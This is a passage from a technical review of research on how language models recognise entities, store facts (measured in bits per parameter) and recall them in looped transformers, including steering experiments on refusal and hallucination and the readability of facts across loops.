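A model can also hallucinate because it fails to detect that it lacks a fact. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this in Google's Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state into a small number of active features, each with its own direction. Some features were active almost only for names the model could recall facts about, and others almost only for names it couldn't. One feature for unknown names responded to "Michael Joordan" but not to "Michael Jordan". The same features separated known from unknown athletes, films, songs and cities, and in the 2-billion-parameter model they did so best from about layer 9 of 26.

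The researchers tested whether these features affect answers by adding a feature's direction $d$ to the hidden state at the name:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha d.$$

Adding the feature for unknown names made the chat version of the model decline nearly all of 100 questions. It could also make the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the feature for known names reduced refusals slightly, and in one example led the model to invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. These changes were large, about twice the length of the hidden state, but the experiment included a control that added randomly chosen features at the same strength. Removing the direction for unknown names from the model's weights also made refusals much rarer, which is better evidence that the model normally uses that direction.

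The features also affect the extraction step. Attention heads that fetch attributes attend more to known names than to unknown ones. When Ferrando and colleagues added the feature for unknown names, these heads attended less even to known names. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

Anthropic reported a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. According to the summary in *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the model declines to answer by default, and features for known names suppress this refusal. Anthropic's researchers suggest that hallucinations often occur when the suppression goes wrong. For example, a familiar name could suppress the refusal even though the model doesn't know the particular fact.

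In such a case, the model needs to decline, because trying again to recall a fact it never stored can't help. PLI's layers come well after these features appear, so the new layers can't change whether the model first recognises the name. They could still strengthen or weaken later attention's response to that signal. Comparing how often a model declines questions about invented people with and without the new layers would show which they do.

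## Training experiments with known facts

When Llama-3-8B answers that the capital of Washington State is Olympia, nobody knows how often that fact appeared in its training text, or whether the model recalled it or worked it out from related text. Researchers can remove both uncertainties by training small models from scratch on randomly invented facts. In these experiments, running layers again can bring out facts that a model has stored, but it doesn't add any. The depth at which a fact appears depends heavily on the model's training and how much it had to store.

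### Measuring knowledge in bits

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people. A program draws each person's details at random and writes them up in varying order, with 50 sentence templates per attribute. Because the details are random, a name gives no clue to the person's university, and a model that reliably gives the right one must have stored it. On a public benchmark, by contrast, a model can often do well by judging which answer is plausible.

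The experimenters also know how much information each fact holds. A random choice among $K$ equally likely values holds $\log_2 K$ bits.

| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| Major | 100 | 6.64 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

A model that has learned which 100,000 of the 160 million possible names exist has stored about another 10.6 bits per person. Including the names, the 100,000 biographies contain about 5.8 million bits.

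Benchmark scores can't be converted into amounts of knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li note that LLaMA-70B scored 63.6% on a test of world knowledge and LLaMA-7B scored 48.9%, but this doesn't mean the larger model stores only 1.3 times as much knowledge.

When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, models stored about 2 bits per parameter, so 100,000 biographies need roughly 2.9 million parameters. With 100 appearances, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites another estimate, 3.6 bits, and gives a range of 2 to 4. A later part of Allen-Zhu's series, *Physics of Language Models* (2025), reports that capacity doesn't depend heavily on the format of the facts.

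When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, even models without any MLPs stored close to 2 bits per parameter. Attention layers can evidently store facts about as efficiently when a model has no MLPs, although causal tracing had pointed to the middle-layer MLPs as the main site of recall in GPT-2 XL. Where a transformer stores facts therefore depends partly on which components it has.

At 2 bits per parameter, an extra layer in Llama-3-8B could store about 436 million bits if it were trained to capacity. PLI adds its layer without this training, so the layer adds no facts.

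### Looped models store no more facts

The loops discussed earlier were mostly additions to finished models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, instead trained models to run their whole stack several times from the start. To measure storage, they used models of 1 to 40 million parameters and biographies of 20,000 to 500,000 people, with 1,000 appearances each. They calculated the bits stored per parameter as

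$$R = \frac{N\left[\log_2\!\left(N_0/e^{p_1}\right) + \log_2\!\left(S_0/e^{p_2}\right)\right]}{P}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of people, $P$ the number of parameters, $N_0$ the number of possible names and $S_0$ the number of possible combinations of attributes. The model's average losses per person, in nats, are $p_1$ for the name and $p_2$ for the attributes. If the model predicts every attribute with certainty, $p_2$ is 0 and the second term is the full 47.6 bits. Each 0.69 nats of attribute loss reduces that term by one bit.

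Models stored about 2 bits per parameter whether they ran their layers once or four times. But looping helped models combine what they had stored. In one task, a model had to work out a nested arithmetic expression modulo 23 without writing out any steps. The table shows the models' accuracy by the number of operations.

| Model | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, run once | 21.5 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
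| 2 layers, run six times | 98.1 | 96.3 | 78.0 |
| 3 layers, run four times | 97.9 | 95.8 | 92.2 |
| 12 layers, run once | 93.6 | 94.4 | 34.8 |

The looped models beat a 12-layer model that does the same amount of computation, even though it has four to six times as many distinct layers. These results are the best of three runs, which favours designs whose results vary a lot, but the gaps at 24 operations are large. Looped models also needed fewer training examples to learn to answer questions that combine three facts, such as who taught the instructor of someone's teacher.

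Zhu and colleagues then trained two large looped models, called Ouro, on 7.7 trillion tokens of ordinary text. To check that loops mainly help reasoning, they compared MMLU scores after one loop and after four. The table also includes two subjects they don't highlight.

| MMLU subject | One loop | Four loops |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 31.0 | 79.1 |
| Global facts | 36.0 | 39.0 |
| High-school geography | 44.4 | 81.8 |
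| World religions | 42.1 | 72.5 |

As expected, scores improved far more in mathematics than in global facts. But they also rose 37 points in geography and 30 in world religions, which depend on stored knowledge too. The weights are the same after one loop as after four, so the extra loops can't have added facts. They may have made stored facts available to the output, or helped the model understand the questions.

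### Factual questions at equal compute

Running a layer four times costs as much as running four different layers once. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, compared these two ways of using computation in 116 training runs. Every model ran 20 layers per token, but some reached that number by running a shared block two, four or eight times. At the same width, these looped models had only about 61%, 41% and 31% of the unlooped model's parameters. The researchers estimated the size of the unlooped model that would perform equally well as

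$$N_{\text{eff}} = N_{\text{once}} + r^{\varphi} N_{\text{rec}},$$

where $N_{\text{once}}$ counts the parameters that run once and $N_{\text{rec}}$ those that run $r$ times. If $\varphi$ is 1, repeating a block is as good as adding new ones. If it is 0, repetition achieves nothing.

For predicting ordinary text, a block run $r$ times was equivalent to about $r^{\varphi}$ separate blocks, with $\varphi = 0.46$. A looped model with 410 million parameters and $r = 4$ matched an unlooped one with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as one with a billion. On factual questions without a source text, the unlooped model did best at all six compute budgets. The estimate of $\varphi$ for these questions was 0.58, so a block run four times was equivalent to about $4^{0.58}$, or 2.2, separate blocks.

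A value above zero can be consistent with the finding that loops add no storage. The score was the probability a model assigned to the right answer, which also rises when a model gets better at interpreting the question or ruling out unlikely answers. Most facts in ordinary text appear far fewer than 1,000 times, so these models were probably not limited by storage alone. The study doesn't confirm that loops help reasoning, because its results on mathematics and reasoning were too noisy to rank the models.

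In *Closing the Loop*, Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with larger models, all trained on the same 310 billion tokens. With three loops, their 1.4-billion-parameter model does as much computation per token as the unlooped 3.9-billion-parameter model.

| Benchmark | 1.4B, unlooped | 1.4B, three loops | 3.9B, unlooped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions about a given passage) | 38.6 | 57.4 | 58.6 |
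| GSM8K | 69.1 | 81.6 | 82.8 |
| MMLU | 46.5 | 55.9 | 58.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 17.5 | 24.3 | 28.2 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 57.3 | 58.9 | 67.9 |

Looping the smaller model closed 94% of its gap with the larger unlooped model on DROP, where the prompt contains the facts, but 81% on MMLU and only 15% on HellaSwag. Marchenko and colleagues suggest that the larger model's extra parameters store more facts. They trained each model only once, and the looped model used about four times as much training compute as the unlooped model of the same size.

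*Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (2026) found a similar difference in models of about 200 million parameters. When each layer could run up to three times, prediction loss fell by 22% on mathematics but only 5% on commonsense questions.

### When a stored fact becomes readable

These results measure a model's knowledge after its final loop. *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?* (Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of that knowledge can be decoded earlier in the computation. Its main models ran a block of 11 layers four or eight times. The researchers trained them on facts about 20,000, 50,000 or 100,000 invented people and scored only the prediction after the final loop, so training did not reward early answers.

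They decoded each hidden state with the model's own output head and with a tuned lens. Unlike Belrose and colleagues, they trained the lens to predict the correct answers, so it might memorise those answers itself. To guard against this, they trained it on 60% of the people and tested it on another 35% that only the model had learned. They kept the last 5% out of all training, and for those people the lens always scored worse than a blind guess.

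Their measure, readable bits, is the information in a fact minus the information still missing from the read-out:

$$M(t) = H_0 - \mathrm{CE}(t).$$

An attribute with $K$ possible values has source entropy $H_0 = \log_2 K$. The cross-entropy $\mathrm{CE}(t)$ is the average of $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability that the read-out at depth $t$ assigns to the correct value. Birth city has 200 possible values, so $H_0 = \log_2 200 = 7.64$ bits.

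| Probability of the correct city | Cross-entropy | Readable bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.97 | −2.32 |
| 0.005 (a blind guess) | 7.64 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 3.32 | 4.32 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 6.64 |
| 1 | 0 | 7.64 |

A negative score means the read-out favours wrong cities so strongly that it does worse than a blind guess. As with other read-outs, the fact may still be in the hidden state.

By the final loop, the lens could read 8.93 of a possible 9.32 bits per attribute, whether the model had stored facts about 20,000 people or 100,000, but the models' top answer was right only about 80% of the time. These figures are compatible, because a model that was certain and correct on 60% of facts and split its probability equally between two values on the rest would lose 0.4 bits on average and get 80% right. Accuracy hardly changed with the number of people, so the errors probably don't come from a lack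 of storage.

#### The effect of load

The table shows how deep into each model the lens first reached half of its final score. The approximate number of layers run is in brackets.

| People stored | One pass of 11 layers | Four loops (44 layers) | Eight loops (88 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 65% (7) | 25% (11) | 23% (20) |
| 50,000 | 83% (9) | 40% (18) | 42% (37) |
| 100,000 | 92% (10) | 65% (29) | 61% (54) |

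The 25% figure is an upper limit because the researchers measured looped models only at the end of each loop, and this model had already passed the halfway mark by the end of the first loop.

The more people a model stored, the later their facts became readable. This happened well below the storage limit, since even 100,000 biographies amount to about 1.2 bits for each of the 4.9 million parameters in the looped layers.

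The looped models recall facts at an earlier fraction of their depth, but only after more layers have run. With 100,000 people, the single-pass model reached the halfway mark after about 10 layers and the four-loop model after about 29. Recall doesn't require 29 layers, since 10 were enough in a model with the same number of parameters. The models seem to spread recall over whatever depth they have. Similarly, the eight-loop models needed 1.8 to 1.9 times as many loops as the four-loop models to reach 95% of their final score.

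Massoli and colleagues also trained models with 44 or 88 separate layers, which reached half their final score only at 81–99% of their depth. Ordinary language models, too, learn from the prediction after their final layer, so training may not push them to make an answer readable any earlier. This is another possible reason why DoLa's read-outs of names keep changing near the final layer.

#### Supervising every loop

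Massoli and colleagues tested how much the training signal matters by retraining eight of the looped designs with a prediction scored after every loop. Nearly all the information then became readable after the first loop, where the models' own read-outs reached 8.89 to 8.90 bits, within 0.02 bits of their final score. The final scores were almost the same as those of the models trained only on the last loop, so scoring every loop affected when the facts became readable but not how many the models stored.

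The new models also had a separate normalisation step for each loop's read-out, so the researchers changed two things at once. But the tuned lens showed the same difference in the hidden states. After the first loop, its readings were 8.92 to 8.93 bits for the new models and −0.6 to 5.3 bits for the original models, so the better early scores don't come just from better decoding of the same states. The researchers trained each version of each design once.

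The original models' early read-outs could also be confident and wrong. With training data on 100,000 people, the researchers stopped the models as soon as the output head's highest probability averaged at least 50% over the answer's tokens. The models stopped after 1.2 to 1.3 loops on average, and only 4% of the four-loop model's answers and 1% of the eight-loop model's were right, compared with about 80% after the final loop. In the models trained on every loop, stopping after the first loop lowered accuracy by at most about half a percentage point.

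Extra passes can therefore make a stored fact readable, but the number needed depends on the training rather than the fact. The same biographies became readable after one loop with some training setups and only near the end with others. So a fact becoming readable late is weak evidence that recall needs many layers, or that adding layers to a finished model would improve its recall.

### Recognising a name and recalling a fact

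Massoli and colleagues also examined how the hidden states change while a fact becomes readable. Using six paraphrases of each of 1,000 people's biographies, they measured how much of the variation between hidden states came from differences between individuals (the key) and how much came from differences between correct answers, such as two birth cities (the value). They subtracted from each share the amount that random groupings would explain.

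For people in the training data, the key's share fell from 81–83% after the first loop to 66–76% after the last. The value's share grew over the loops to 15–17% with 20,000 people, but only to 5% with 100,000. The answers were no less readable by the end despite this smaller share.

For people the model had never learned about, the key's share was almost the same, but the value's share stayed near zero. So a model can clearly tell a name apart from all others without having stored anything about the person. This fits the order Geva and colleagues found, in which enrichment comes before extraction.

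### Redirecting a chain of facts

A model doesn't necessarily use every fact that can be decoded from its hidden states. Massoli and colleagues tested this on a looped model released by Kohli and colleagues, which runs its four layers six times. The model had learned facts about 200 entities linked by 10 relations, and it answered questions that combine several facts. An invented example is "Who is the boss of the neighbour of Ann's teacher?" Such questions don't name the intermediate entities, here the teacher and the neighbour, but linear classifiers could decode them from the hidden states in the order of the chain.

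Suppose that Ann's teacher is Ben. The researchers would take a second question with the same remaining steps, in which the teacher is Carla, and transfer part of its hidden state $h^{\text{donor}}$ to the first question at one token position:

$$h' = h + P\,(h^{\text{donor}} - h).$$

The matrix $P$ keeps only the directions that the classifiers use to tell entities apart, which make up 199 of the state's 768 dimensions. If the model uses this information, it should now name the boss of Carla's neighbour.

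The table gives the results for questions with ten steps. The control made an equally large change in random directions.

| Patch at the start of | Answer follows the patch | Answer follows it in the control |
|---|---|---|
| Loop 2 | 97.2% | 15.7% |
| Loop 3 | 94.3% | 18.8% |
| Loop 4 | 79.1% | 9.9% |
| Loop 5 | 88.4% | 20.8% |

When the second question reached the same entity by a different route, the patch left the original answer unchanged in over 99.5% of cases. The model evidently represents "Ben" in much the same way whichever route it takes, and uses that representation to look up the next fact. This is stronger causal evidence than back-patching provides, because the researchers chose where to patch using separate questions and included a random control, but it comes from a single trained model.

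They also ran the models for more loops than in training. Models trained with six loops on chains of up to 13 steps could handle 15 steps with a seventh loop. Further loops didn't help, and the limit fell to 14 steps at nine and ten loops. One loop beyond those used in training can therefore produce answers the model couldn't produce before, at least in a model that learned to reuse its layers. Models trained with a varying number of loops handled 25 steps with ten loops, but they had also trained on longer chains.

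### From synthetic biographies to Llama-3

Massoli and colleagues caution that synthetic tasks don't establish whether recall works the same way in models trained on natural text. Results from large looped models are some reason to doubt that it does. Both Ouro and Marchenko and colleagues' model learned from predictions after every loop, but one loop was far from enough. The 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro scored 41.2 on MMLU after one loop and 67.5 after four, and Marchenko and colleagues' model scored 40.8 and 56.8. MMLU tests understanding and reasoning as well as recall, so these scores don't isolate recall. But they show that near-complete recall after one loop in a small model doesn't guarantee good factual answers after one loop in a large one.

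The load results also can't be converted into a layer number for Llama-3-8B. The 92% figure for single-pass models would correspond to about layer 29 of 32, but nobody knows how heavily training loaded Llama-3 compared with the small models. Facts also appeared in its training data with very different frequencies, mixed with text that contained little worth storing. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, adding seven tokens of such text for every useful one cut the storage of facts that appeared 100 times by a factor of 20. Marking the useful text with a special token reduced the loss to a factor of two. Multiplying Llama-3's parameter count by two bits therefore doesn't show how much it has stored.

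The biographies also omit much of what makes real hallucinations difficult. Each person has only one birth city, so no popular false answer competes with the true one. Unlike many real facts, the invented ones can't be partly predicted from others. None of these small models went through the post-training that teaches an assistant when to decline a question.

None of the experiments inserted a blended layer after training, but the biographies would make such a test easy to interpret. Researchers could train an ordinary model on them, insert PLI's layers, and measure accuracy separately for people who were in the training data and people who weren't. The new layers would be helping recall if accuracy rose only for the first group, but not if the model merely became more confident about everyone.
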